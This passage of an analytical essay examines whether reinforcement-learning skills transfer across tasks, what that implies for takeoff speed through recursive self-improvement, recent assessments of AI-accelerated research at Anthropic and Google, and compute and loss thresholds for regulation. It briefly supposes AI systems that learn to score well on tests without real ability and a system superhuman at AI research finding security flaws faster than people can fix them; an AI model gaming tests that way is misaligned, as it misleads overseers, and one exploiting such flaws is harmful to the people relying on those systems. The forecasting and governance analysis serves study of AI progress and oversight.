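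Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers and terminals, but replies that most jobs depend on skills specific to one company. A biologist might have to recognise a type of immune cell in slides prepared by one laboratory's own method, and nobody will build a training pipeline for that. This is a good reason to want models that learn better, but it doesn't support the inference, because the purchases Patel cites are for common programs, where teaching the skill once makes the most sense.

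A developer could buy a reinforcement-learning environment for making PowerPoint slides and still expect a far more capable model in two years. Developers sell to businesses now, and the environment could pay for itself within months.

### Amodei's GPT-2 analogy

Patel put the argument to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in a February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. (One of the episode's sponsors, Labelbox, sells environments.) Amodei answered by comparing GPT-1 with GPT-2. GPT-1 was trained on a narrow set of fiction, about a billion words by Amodei's recollection, and getting better at that kind of text didn't help much with other kinds. GPT-2 did generalise, after training on a broad range of web pages. For instance, it could continue the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices, a crude form of linear regression that nobody had taught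 it.

Amodei thinks RL is following the same path. It began with mathematics competitions, widened to code and is now widening to many other tasks. Anthropic builds environments "because we want to generalize", not to cover every skill. On this view, an Excel environment is like one web page among millions in a pretraining set, included to help the model generalize rather than to teach it that page.

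Amodei also told Patel that Anthropic already sees substantial generalisation from tasks that a program can check to tasks that one can't, but gave no figures. Just before that, he had said that his "one little bit of fundamental uncertainty" over long timescales was about the uncheckable tasks, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. These tasks belong in the bottom row of the opening section's table, where transfer would matter most.

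The history is less tidy than the analogy needs. The largest GPT-2 model had more than ten times as many parameters as GPT-1, so size as well as breadth could explain the improvement. Web text also had several advantages that environments lack:

- People wrote it for their own reasons, so it covers things that no developer would have thought to include. Environments contain only what somebody decided to build, which was also Sutskever's point.
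- Predicting the next word needs no grader. Web text could therefore include legal arguments and love letters, while an RL task has to come with some way to score it.
- Every word is a small lesson. An attempt of 100,000 tokens may produce a single score.
- Researchers could measure generalisation cheaply, by checking how well a model predicted other kinds of text. Amodei recalls having many such measures. Developers have published nothing comparable for RL.

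Patel's later essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, adds that a training task has to be "grindable", meaning that thousands of agents can attempt it in identical copies. A software repository meets this condition, but Amazon would block agents from its checkout page, so somebody has to build a replica. Nobody can build a replica of an election or a court case that is faithful enough to train on. If that is right, RL can become very broad and still leave out whole categories of work. The XLand agents had a similar limit, since they were flexible only about what their generator varied.

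One point in the analogy's favor, which Amodei didn't mention, is that RL starts from a model already trained on text from the web, so the environments only have to teach it how to use that knowledge. That could take far less variety than pretraining did. It would count against the analogy if a developer kept adding new kinds of environment and scores on the kinds left out of training stopped rising.

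Amodei also said that a model trained on short contexts (the amount of text it can work with at once) may get worse when it has to handle longer ones. Patel takes this as a sign of weak transfer, with practice on short tasks not preparing a model for long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into it. He probably is, because Amodei was discussing how much text a model can process, and a model could fail at that even if it had all the skills the task requires.

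### What developers' own tests show

The most useful statement from a developer is in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), which includes an experiment. An agent generated 1,827 environments, each with its own data, tools and checking program. One task is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou that never repeats a restaurant and stays within spending limits that depend on the price of the hotel. Such a plan is hard to find but easy to check. DeepSeek took a fine-tuned version of V3.2 and ran RL on these tasks alone. Scores rose substantially on three tests of tool use whose environments were not in the training. A model given RL only on code and search did not improve on the same tests.

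Narrow training failed and broad training worked, as Amodei described. But the generated tasks were close to the tests, since both require a model to call unfamiliar tools to satisfy a list of conditions. The broad training was therefore also the more similar training, and the experiment can't show whether breadth or similarity mattered.

*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) appears to contradict DeepSeek's negative result. It credits RL on coding agents with gains in other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning. But it also says the training set included terminal work, web development and general tool use, so the model may have trained directly on some of the other tasks.

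In Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5*, the Qwen team attributes most of its latest post-training gains to scaling up "virtually all RL tasks and environments we could conceive". The team says it aimed for difficult, generalisable environments and didn't optimise for particular metrics. Its evidence is the model's average ranking on five agent benchmarks, which can't show how much of the gain came from kinds of task the model wasn't trained on. Even if nothing transferred, a developer would still build every environment it could conceive of.

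### Mechanize's forecast

In June 2025, Mechanize's founders took a position between Patel's and Amodei's in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They accepted that the abilities RL produced at the time generalised poorly beyond the contexts used in training, and attributed this to the small number of training environments. They predicted that models trained on thousands of diverse environments would adapt quickly to entirely new tasks, much as GPT-3 could do many tasks from a few examples when earlier models had needed fine-tuning for each.

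They also estimated how much practice this would take, measured by how long people would need for the same tasks. DeepSeek-R1 had trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes each, that is

$$\frac{600{,}000 \times 5 \text{ minutes}}{525{,}600 \text{ minutes per year}} \approx 5.7 \text{ years}$$

R1's RL stage used about $6 \times 10^{23}$ operations. A run comparable to frontier pretraining would use about $6 \times 10^{26}$, or 1,000 times as many. If the number of attempts per task stayed the same, that would cover tasks representing roughly 6,000 years of human work. Barnett and colleagues settled on 10,000 years as the right order of magnitude and compared it to the work that went into Windows Server 2008 or the game GTA V. But these figures count every hour of the year, including sleep and weekends. At 2,000 working hours a year, 6,000 years becomes about 25,000.

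The bigger problem is that the 10,000-year figure measures only how much practice would use up a pretraining-sized budget, not whether the resulting skills would transfer. A developer could spend all 10,000 years on algebra. The claim that this much varied practice would produce general ability rests on the comparison with GPT-3.

Nobody could write that many tasks by hand, so Barnett and colleagues proposed replication training. The model receives a detailed specification of an existing program and must write one that behaves identically. The original program supplies the correct answers, and the internet has plenty of software to copy. They expected this to teach careful reading, recovery from mistakes and persistence over long projects. They admitted that good tests would be hard to write and that exact copying is an unusual kind of software work. They also doubted that it would teach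 management or planning outside software.

Mechanize sells environments. When Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) launched the company, they disclosed that its investors include Patel and Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher.

### The forecast since June 2025

The supply of RL environments has grown about as Mechanize predicted. Anthropic has thousands, and DeepSeek still generates tasks on a large scale. RL budgets were still short of Mechanize's prediction. In December 2025, DeepSeek said its RL budget was over 10% of the cost of pretraining.

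Replicating software is now used both to test models and to train them. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, models rebuild whole programs without seeing the source code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251, and failed only one of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI thinks the job would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks without AI. Opus 4.7 led the benchmark at its release with 56%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%. Models may have seen some of the original code in pretraining, although Epoch AI found successes on programs that the models showed no sign of having memorised. If developers had adopted replication training, that could explain the improvement, but so could any other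 advance in their models.

Academic groups have trained on such tasks openly. *MindForge* (2026) recorded a strong agent rebuilding command-line programs and used the recordings to teach small models. In *ProgramGym*, Yang, Bao and colleagues (2026) turned 1,648 of an initial 30,459 code repositories into environments with about 400 tests each. Building the environments took 137 billion tokens, or 83 million each. If every program took a person as long as gotree, the collection would represent 15 to 130 years of round-the-clock work, at most about 1% of Mechanize's target.

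Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B on a stronger model's successful attempts in the environments. The table shows the average share of tests passed on ProgramBench, a separate benchmark in which models rebuild programs.

| Way of working | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| One continuous session | 34.9% | 42.8% |
| Separate rounds of analysis, coding and review | 55.7% | 56.3% |

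Training added 8 points when the model worked in one session but only half a point when it followed a better procedure. Much of what the model learned may have been how to organise the work, which instructions could provide without training. Yang and colleagues also used imitation instead of RL and tested only on rebuilding programs. No one has publicly tested the forecast's central claim that enough practice of this kind makes a model good at other things.

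### Four reasons to buy the same environment

In his later essay, Patel says developers are betting that training across thousands of diverse environments will produce general problem-solving skills, and he calls the outcome "an open empirical question". In December he had taken the same spending as a sign that developers expected poor generalisation. The spending is consistent with both readings and with at least two others.

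| Reason to buy a PowerPoint environment | What the developer would buy next |
|---|---|
| Weak transfer: the model won't learn slides any other way | An environment for each further program that customers use |
| Breadth: one more kind of practice improves general skill | Whatever least resembles the existing collection |
| Reliability: the model can make slides but fails too often to sell | More tasks in the same valuable programs |
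| Benchmarks: public tests include slides | Tasks that resemble the tests |

Reliability gets too little attention in this argument. Amodei told Patel that in a little over a year, models had improved from about 15% to between 65% and 70% on OSWorld, a test of operating a computer. An agent that fails a third of its tasks has clearly learned something general about computers, but few businesses would let it use their accounts unsupervised. A developer would therefore pay for more practice even if transfer had brought the agent to 65%.

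What developers choose to build is more informative than how much they spend, but still ambiguous. Microsoft Research's *Echoverse* (2026) favours faithful environments over numerous ones and targets abilities that agents lack. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes collecting failures reported by DeepSeek's employees and generating new environments from them. Repairing known failures this way suggests that transfer or reliability is weak. The vendor Surge AI, by contrast, promotes transfer as the right thing to measure, and warns that a test set drawn from the training environments can't show whether gains carry over to others. Vendors would have little reason to advertise transfer if buyers wanted only coverage.

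A better way to separate the explanations is to track what each new ability costs. Let $C_n$ be the cost, in expert hours and computing, of bringing a model to an 80% success rate on the $n$th new kind of work. If nothing transfers, $C_n$ stays roughly level. If breadth produces transfer, it should fall as the collection grows. Suppose each doubling of the number of kinds cuts the cost of the next one by 20%. Then

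$$C_{100} = C_1 \times 0.8^{\log_2 100} \approx 0.23\,C_1$$

and all hundred kinds together cost about a third of what they would without transfer. Total spending can't reveal this, because a developer that finds new abilities getting cheaper may simply buy more of them. If reliability is the motive, the cost of reaching 80% could fall while the cost of going from 80% to 99% stays high. If benchmarks are the motive, gains should be much smaller on private tests of the same work.

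The cost could also fall because pretraining is improving and models now build many of the environments, or rise because developers tackle the easiest work first. Using the same base model throughout and choosing the order of the tasks at random would remove most of these effects. A cheaper check is to record how well the model does on each new kind of environment before training on it. Developers probably have many of these scores already from checking how hard their tasks are, and they could publish the averages over time without naming any environments.

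## How transfer would change takeoff speed

Takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from roughly human-level usefulness to far beyond it. People who expect this to take only a year or two usually base their forecast on recursive self-improvement, a feedback loop in which AI systems do AI research that produces better systems, which then do the next round of research faster. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a strong version, the software-only intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms cause a comparatively fast takeoff while the world's total computing power stays constant.

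### Where transfer enters the research loop

The loop speeds up only if research gets faster more quickly than it gets harder. Suppose each generation of models makes research $s$ times as fast, while the next improvement is $h$ times as hard to find. If the first generation takes $T$ months to develop, the $n$th takes

$$T_n = T\left(\frac{h}{s}\right)^{n-1}$$

With $T$ = 12, $s$ = 1.5 and $h$ = 1.2, each generation takes 80% as long as the one before. The first ten take about 4.5 years, compared with ten years at a constant pace. If $h$ is also 1.5, every generation still takes a year.

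The formula covers only progress in AI research, and it could hold even if the models stayed poor at everything else. Transfer determines how much skill at AI research improves skill in other fields. If the transfer ratio between the two is close to 1, a model that becomes superhuman at designing training runs will also become far better at medicine and diplomacy. If the ratio is close to 0, the automated researchers will have to train models for medicine separately, with environments, graders and data they may not have.

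Automated researchers might also help other fields indirectly, by inventing a training method that needs much less data. Such a method would help with medicine even if none of the researchers' own skills transferred. Much of the dispute about takeoff is about this indirect route.

Transfer also matters within AI research, because only some of that work is easy to grade. A program can measure whether a change lowered a model's loss, but not whether an idea deserves a month of computing. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether recent frontier models could discover a new training technique by themselves. The benchmark was a technique, recently published by human researchers, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models had never seen the paper. The agents' best efforts achieved 15% of the technique's gains, despite using thousands of dollars'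 worth of computing. This was a test of only one technique, but the result fits a pattern in which agents already do well at programming, building datasets and improving a defined metric, and less well at whole research projects.

### A model of coverage

A simple model shows how much work transfer could save outside AI research. Divide all useful work into 1,000 task families, such as preparing tax returns or planning clinical trials. The number is invented, and the model is only an illustration. Developers train on a share $x$ of the families, and each untrained family gets a fraction $t$ (the transfer ratio) of the gain that a trained one gets. The average gain, as a share of the trained gain, is

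$$x + (1-x)\,t$$

If developers train on 50 of the 1,000 families, the average is 5% when nothing transfers and 52.5% when $t$ is 0.5. To reach an average of 80%, they have to train on a share

$$x = \frac{0.8 - t}{1 - t}$$

The costs in the table assume 500 tasks per family at $1,000 per task. The last column adds Mechanize's estimate of $2,400 in compute per task.

| Transfer ratio | Families to train | Cost of tasks | Cost with computing |
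|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | $400 million | $1.36 billion |
| 0.5 | 600 | $300 million | $1.02 billion |
| 0.75 | 200 | $100 million | $340 million |

Most of the reduction comes at high ratios. Raising the ratio from 0 to 0.5 means developers would need 200 fewer families, and raising it from 0.5 to 0.75 removes another 400. The published ratios cover almost the whole range. Xi and colleagues found a ratio of 0.08 for agents, at which developers would need 783 families. Huan and colleagues' mathematics experiment gives a ratio of 0.36 without its planning test, at which developers would need 688 families, and 0.80 with the test, at which they would need none.

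The model's result for zero families can't be right, because with nothing trained there is nothing to transfer. The model goes wrong by keeping $t$ fixed, however many families developers train on. Amodei is in effect betting that $t$ rises as they train on more families. Suppose $t$ is 0.1 after training on 50 families and 0.5 after training on 300. The average gain then rises from 14.5% to 65%. If $t$ stayed at 0.1, the gain would reach only 37%.

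The average also doesn't show how evenly the gains are spread. At $t$ = 0.75, every family gets at least three quarters of the gain. At $t$ = 0, an 80% average means that 800 families get the full gain and 200 get nothing, so a job that draws on five families picked at random would have all five covered only about a third of the time ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$). Most jobs combine several kinds of work, so with weak transfer, AI could do almost all of the work in many jobs but be unable to finish it alone, even when the average gain is high.

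### Limits other than money

These sums are affordable. Even $1.36 billion is about 7% of the $19 billion that Barber and Denain's source projected OpenAI would spend on research computing in 2026. If there were really ten times as many task families, the largest companies could still afford the training, though it would strain their budgets.

Expert time is a bigger problem, mainly because it has to come from people in particular specialties. At $100 an hour, a $1,000 task pays for ten hours of work, so 800 families would need 4 million hours, or about 2,000 people working full time for a year. That is a small workforce, but each family needs 5,000 hours from people who know that particular work, and in some specialties only a few hundred people do.

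Somebody also has to grade the attempts. A grader can check a tax return by comparing numbers, but grading a hospital management decision would require waiting to see whether it improved care the next year, and spending more money would not shorten that wait.

Slow feedback is a particular problem in RL because each round of attempts has to finish before the next can begin. Liu and colleagues trained their household and shopping agents for 150 rounds. A run of that length would take five months if each attempt took a day to show a result, and 12.5 years if each took a month. Running more attempts in parallel would make each update more accurate and might reduce the number of rounds somewhat, but it can't make a customer, a patient or a court respond sooner.

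### Reed's case against a takeoff inside the datacentre

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) uses limits of this kind to argue that automating AI research won't rapidly produce superintelligence in most other fields. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Reed expects an isolated AI that improves itself against benchmarks to appear to approach superintelligence while actually learning to score well on tests.

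Reed starts from the claim that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and points out that AI abilities are uneven: a model can beat Stanford law graduates on the bar examination without coming close to practising law, and can still lose at tic-tac-toe. Reed also cites Mechanize's description of its business, in which one engineer spends a week building an environment to fix one observed failure in a frontier model. Reed argues that if RL generalised well, developers would have demonstrated it by now.

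This premise is true only if RL transfers poorly to unseen tasks, and the evidence on that is mixed. The agent experiments support it, but DeepCoder improved at law and finance after RL on code alone. The lack of public claims from developers is weak evidence either way, because a company with strong transfer would want to advertise it but would have to disclose what it had trained on to prove it.

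Reed argues that for most work the practice data does not exist. The internet is full of descriptions of tasks and advice about them, but has few records of people doing them. Code is the main exception, because a program posted online is the work itself. For most other work, Reed compares training a language model to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Reed's example is the card game Dominion, which Claude plays rather badly even though it writes persuasive strategy advice about it. To gauge how much the missing records matter, Reed imagines developing AI coding without the internet, and guesses that it would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour.

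That seems right for manual and face-to-face work. It is less convincing for office work, much of which produces documents. A contract or an audit report is the finished work, just as a program is, even if the drafts and conversations behind it are missing. Reed partly acknowledges this in a footnote that adds some legal, marketing and communications work to the exceptions.

Reed gives two reasons to doubt that simulation could fill the gap. The first is that without access to real results, a model can't measure whether it is improving at a task it doesn't yet understand. Even in programming, METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the fixes that passed automated tests. The second reason comes from the economists Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek. Information about what customers want and what they will pay doesn't exist until they choose among real offers, so a simulator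 can't supply it, however intelligent it is.

The argument from markets is hard to rebut for product design or politics, where success depends on other people's decisions, but much weaker for chemistry, chip design or weapons, where it depends on physics. Those fields still need real experiments, but developers can run them in a laboratory or on a test range without selling AI to the whole economy. Reed doubts that a future Claude could design a superior drone without feedback from prototypes that crash. Reed may be right, but a developer or an army could test prototypes privately.

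If all the premises hold, the pace of AI progress outside coding depends on how fast companies put models to work and persuade customers to share the resulting data. Reed considers a shortcut in which a developer recreates parts of the economy, for instance by building its own factories and paying workers to wear cameras and motion sensors, but thinks this would still be slow and expensive. The work may also keep changing as AI takes over parts of it, making data collected before deployment out of date.

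Reed's conclusion is about where progress happens and how visible it will be. Reed doesn't argue that superintelligence is impossible, or that the world will look normal in 50 years.

### Replies to Reed

The most direct reply is that skill transfers from work that programs can grade to work that they can't. If it does, a model could get good at management without ever receiving a score for it. Amodei has said that Anthropic already sees this, but he gave no figures. The best outside evidence is METR's maintainer reviews. Maintainers rejected about half of the work they reviewed, which suggests partial transfer.

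Another reply is that a model can learn on the job, within its context, as a new employee does. It would need to learn quickly, but it wouldn't need practice data in advance. Reed answers that researchers can't develop a good learning method without a varied set of real problems to test it on. The grid-world experiment by Chen and colleagues is some evidence against this claim. It suggests that a model can practise some of the skill of learning in environments that don't come from customers, though the ones in the experiment are far simpler than a company.

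Better sample efficiency, meaning more learning from each example, could also weaken the argument. Reed answers that no efficiency gain will help a model that has no relevant data, but that describes only a model with no contact with the world outside the datacentre. Suppose a skill takes 100,000 real attempts to learn today, and automated researchers make learning 1,000 times as efficient. The model would then need 100 attempts, which a pilot project with a few customers could provide. Real-world contact would still be necessary, as Reed says, but it could be brief, at least for work that shows results quickly. I think the essay's weakest point is that it treats needing real-world contact and needing a long period of it as nearly the same thing.

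### Better environments and the existing trend

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research gave a different reason to doubt a sudden takeoff. He argued that better RL environments were already part of the trend, having driven a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025. He was replying to people who argued in 2025 that developers had scaled up RL with poor environments, so progress would jump once they bought good ones. A steady trend is the sum of many advances, each of which can feel like a breakthrough to the people working on it, and progress would have slowed without them.

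The same reasoning applies if developers move more staff and money into RL environments. They have to take those resources from other projects, which were presumably worth nearly as much. Progress would jump only if environments had been neglected so far and were much more valuable than the projects they displaced, and Greenblatt saw little public evidence of that.

Trends do sometimes break. Greenblatt counts perhaps two massive breaks in about 20 years, when deep learning first worked at substantial scale and when developers began scaling up generative pretraining. If such breaks arrive at random about once a decade, the chance of at least one in the next three years is

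$$1 - e^{-3/10} \approx 26\%$$

The chance is 14% at a rate of one every 20 years and 35% at one every seven years, which Greenblatt also finds reasonable. Even the trend was fast. Extending it for three years from 2025 implied that AI would complete half of the self-contained, easily checked software tasks that take professionals a month.

This argument holds at any transfer ratio, because the past trend already includes the transfer that past environments produced. It would fail if the ratio changed, as Mechanize predicted it would once training covered thousands of varied environments. If the ratio rose, each new environment would be more valuable than the last, so past trends would be a poor guide.

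Greenblatt also considered whether AIs might start to build their own environments, which could make progress faster than exponential by the same mechanism as automated research. Greenblatt expected this effect to build up gradually, because AIs would help people make mediocre environments long before they could make excellent ones alone. Greenblatt guessed that engineers need a few days to create a good new class of environment. To do the same, a model would have to succeed at least 80% of the time on 24-hour tasks, which seemed about three years away.

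The DeepSeek and *Agent-World* collections show that models were building environments in bulk sooner than that. The quality of these environments is harder to judge, and most are simple databases with tools, which may not be what Greenblatt meant by "excellent". Their effect has also looked gradual, since the *Agent-World* gains shrank as the collection grew.

### Progress from better data

Forecasters often divide AI progress into more compute and better algorithms, where "algorithms" covers everything that compute doesn't explain. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that a large part of this remainder is better data. Qwen3 performs vastly better than Llama 2, although their architectures and training set-ups are practically identical. Millidge attributes the difference almost entirely to Qwen3 having more data, and data much closer to the abilities that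 developers test.

If Millidge is right, AI research looks like a weaker indirect route to improving AI at everything else. A better algorithm could improve a model at every subject at once, but better medical data mainly improves it at medicine. Millidge compares current practice to the expert systems of earlier decades, for which programmers wrote down specialists' knowledge rule by rule. Millidge thinks covering every human skill this way would be very slow and unlikely to lead suddenly to superintelligence.

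Millidge admits he offers no detailed evidence and proposes testing this by training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same amount of computing. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports a similar experiment. It combined a typical model recipe and a typical public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025. At the largest scale, newer data cut the computing needed for a given test score by a factor of 12.0, and newer model recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7.

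When the essay measured both improvements together, computing needs fell by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44, so they overlap or the estimates are noisy. The largest runs used $10^{19}$ operations, and frontier pretraining uses tens of millions of times more. Small models can learn only part of what is in their training data, so good data may help them more than it helps large ones. The essay also suggests that better model designs mattered mainly because they made enormous training runs possible, a benefit that an experiment with small models can't detect.

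The experiment covers only pretraining, so it doesn't measure what RL environments contribute. Its datasets were mostly different selections from the same scrape of the web. This matters for takeoff because an automated researcher can try thousands of ways to filter existing text and keep the best. The essay credits Greenblatt with the point that much past data progress was of this kind. But someone has to collect new data to record how a nurse or a negotiator works. Automation could therefore greatly speed up data progress for a while, with progress then slowing as the improvements available from existing text ran out. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* likewise counts data as part of software progress and calls the usual term "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer.

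### What Anthropic's and Google's progress shows so far

Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up its research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Taken literally, that means progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old rate instead of 2 times.

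METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

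A doubling is faster than Greenblatt expected, at least at this one company. Greenblatt's narrower claim, that a rapid improvement in environments wouldn't cause a jump, may still be right, because outsiders can't tell how much of the AI help with research, if any, went into building environments. The evidence on Millidge's claim is just as unclear. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen much faster since early 2026, but nobody outside the company knows whether better data or better algorithms caused the change.

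This evidence is consistent with both Reed's argument and the opposite view. Reed predicts rapid improvement on tasks with clear answers and slower improvement elsewhere, and METR measured mostly tasks with clear answers. To tell the two views apart, METR would need an equally good measure of performance on tasks without clear answers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that even the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

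In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI was automating some components of AI research and development, with humans still involved, but found no significant end-to-end acceleration. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, 2026) reports that Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon scored above trend, which Google attributed to more computing and organisational investment.

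On 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). According to Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026), AI systems now help with tasks including designing architectures, tuning settings, generating training data and debugging. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that this process runs without people.

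Both statements could be true. AI may have become more useful between them, although seven weeks is a short time. More likely, they concern different questions. If ideas are getting harder to find, progress would slow without new help, so AI could contribute a great deal and only keep the pace steady. Greenblatt makes the same point about environments. The faster release schedule is weak evidence of acceleration, because the four Gemini 4 models released between 13 October and 18 November offered different trade-offs between speed and depth and were not successive generations.

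Partial automation also gives limited speed-ups. Suppose the 12% of code changes that needed no human had previously taken 12% of engineers' time. Automating them would make the work only about 14% faster ($1/0.88 \approx 1.14$), not counting any time AI saved on the other changes. The speed-up grows quickly only when the human share becomes small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR observed no bottlenecks that would stop further acceleration, and says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. One reason to doubt that extrapolation is that the agents achieved 15% of the gains from one human technique, though models are improving fast enough that the test could soon be out of date.

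### Why the transfer ratio does not fix the speed

Weak transfer need not mean a slow takeoff, because AI research is among the work developers train models for most directly. Reed's exceptions include coding, where developers use their own models and collect the feedback themselves. The research loop could therefore run at full speed even if models remained mediocre at most other jobs. A system that was superhuman only at AI research and programming could still be dangerous, for example by finding security flaws faster than people could fix them.

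The loop could also speed up environment building. In the table, developers need to reach the 80% average from the coverage model, and the paces are invented.

| Transfer ratio | Families to train | Pace | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 100 a year | 8 years |
| 0 | 800 | 100 in the first year, doubling annually | 3.1 years |
| 0.75 | 200 | 100 a year | 2 years |
| 0.75 | 200 | 10 a year | 20 years |

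With no transfer, a developer whose AIs doubled the pace of training on new skills each year would finish in about three years. To outsiders, this could look much like general intelligence, because models would keep acquiring whatever skills they lacked. But the pace would have to keep doubling despite limits on experts, graders and feedback, which automated researchers can only partly relieve.

Strong transfer need not mean a fast takeoff either, as the last row shows. If good graders and fast feedback exist for only a few kinds of work, developers will be slow to train even the 200 families they need. Transfer also only spreads gains that training has already produced. If models gain 5 points a year on some index of AI research skill and 80% of that carries over, other work gains 4 points. It would gain slightly more, 5 points, if models gained 50 points and only 10% carried over. Shortages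 of computing power for experiments, or ideas that get harder to find, would slow the original gain and therefore the gains in other work.

Even complete transfer would leave some delays. If a model had as much medical knowledge as any doctor, researchers would still have to wait for patients to respond to a new drug, and a factory would still take time to build however good the model's plan was.

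## Measuring progress for regulation: compute, pretraining loss and reinforcement learning

A rule that limits AI progress needs a trigger, meaning a measurement that determines which models the rule covers or when a developer has to stop. Lawmakers and developers have proposed several triggers, and RL affects each differently.

| Measure | When a developer knows it | What RL adds to it |
|---|---|---|
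| Compute used in training | Roughly, before training starts | The operations RL uses, whatever ability they bring |
| Pretraining loss | Before RL starts | Nothing |
| Capability index | After RL | Gains on the tests in the index |
| Held-out tests of particular abilities | After RL | Gains in those abilities |

The earliest available measures are the least accurate at reflecting RL. If a regulator waits for a better measurement, the model will already exist, and its developer may already be using it.

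### Compute thresholds

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The total includes compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, RL or other material modification by the developer. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold, and legislators amended it to follow California's law closely.

The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than $10^{25}$ operations. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 include compute used to improve the model after pretraining, so RL counts. Under the same guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

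These rules do count RL, but they count the operations it uses and not the ability it adds. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which share a base model, show how far apart the two can be. Pretraining takes about six operations per active parameter per token, and V3 has 37 billion active parameters and read 14.8 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$$

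Mechanize estimates that R1's RL stage used about $6 \times 10^{23}$ operations. This raised R1's total training compute by 18%, to $3.9 \times 10^{24}$, which is still well below either threshold. R1 scored 6.6 points higher than V3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which is about a year's progress at the pace of models that don't reason at length. If another company had done the same RL on V3, the added compute would also have been below the EU's one-third line for modifications.

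A compute threshold can still work if the most capable models use the most compute, but that link has weakened. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than $10^{26}$ operations (IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026)). The figure includes RL and other post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). A commenter there points out that because the disclosure covers only "most" models, the largest, such as Mythos and Fable, could have used more.

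California's law covers Anthropic if it has trained even one model above the threshold. But the law requires a published report only for each new model above the threshold, so a highly capable smaller model could be released without one. McCandlish said that relying on the $10^{26}$ threshold alone had already left an incident involving the model-sharing platform Hugging Face outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to $10^{25}$. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes its training is more efficient.

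A lower threshold would cover more models for now, but efficiency will keep improving. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer might be able to pursue research at full speed and stay at the frontier without any training run above $10^{26}$ operations. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) had warned that most planned laws assumed more capable models would come from larger pretraining runs, at a time when developers were turning to reasoning.

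Regulators could keep compute as the measure by limiting a company's total instead of a single run's. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose restricting all the compute a company spends on improving capabilities, and would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress. A company-wide limit would cover RL and the experiments behind it, which may use far more compute than the final run. The limit would slow capabilities work, but it wouldn't show how capable any model had become.

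### OpenAI's proposal to limit pretraining loss

In the November 2026 post that published OpenAI's loss figures, Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, proposed pretraining loss as a shared measure for pacing AI development. Developers would agree on a series of limits, defined partly by loss, and would stop at each one until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring how their models behave.

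Loss is the average surprise of a base model at each token of a text it has not seen:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

If OpenAI used natural logarithms and averaged over tokens, as is usual, a loss of 0.90 means the model gave the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 41%, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%.

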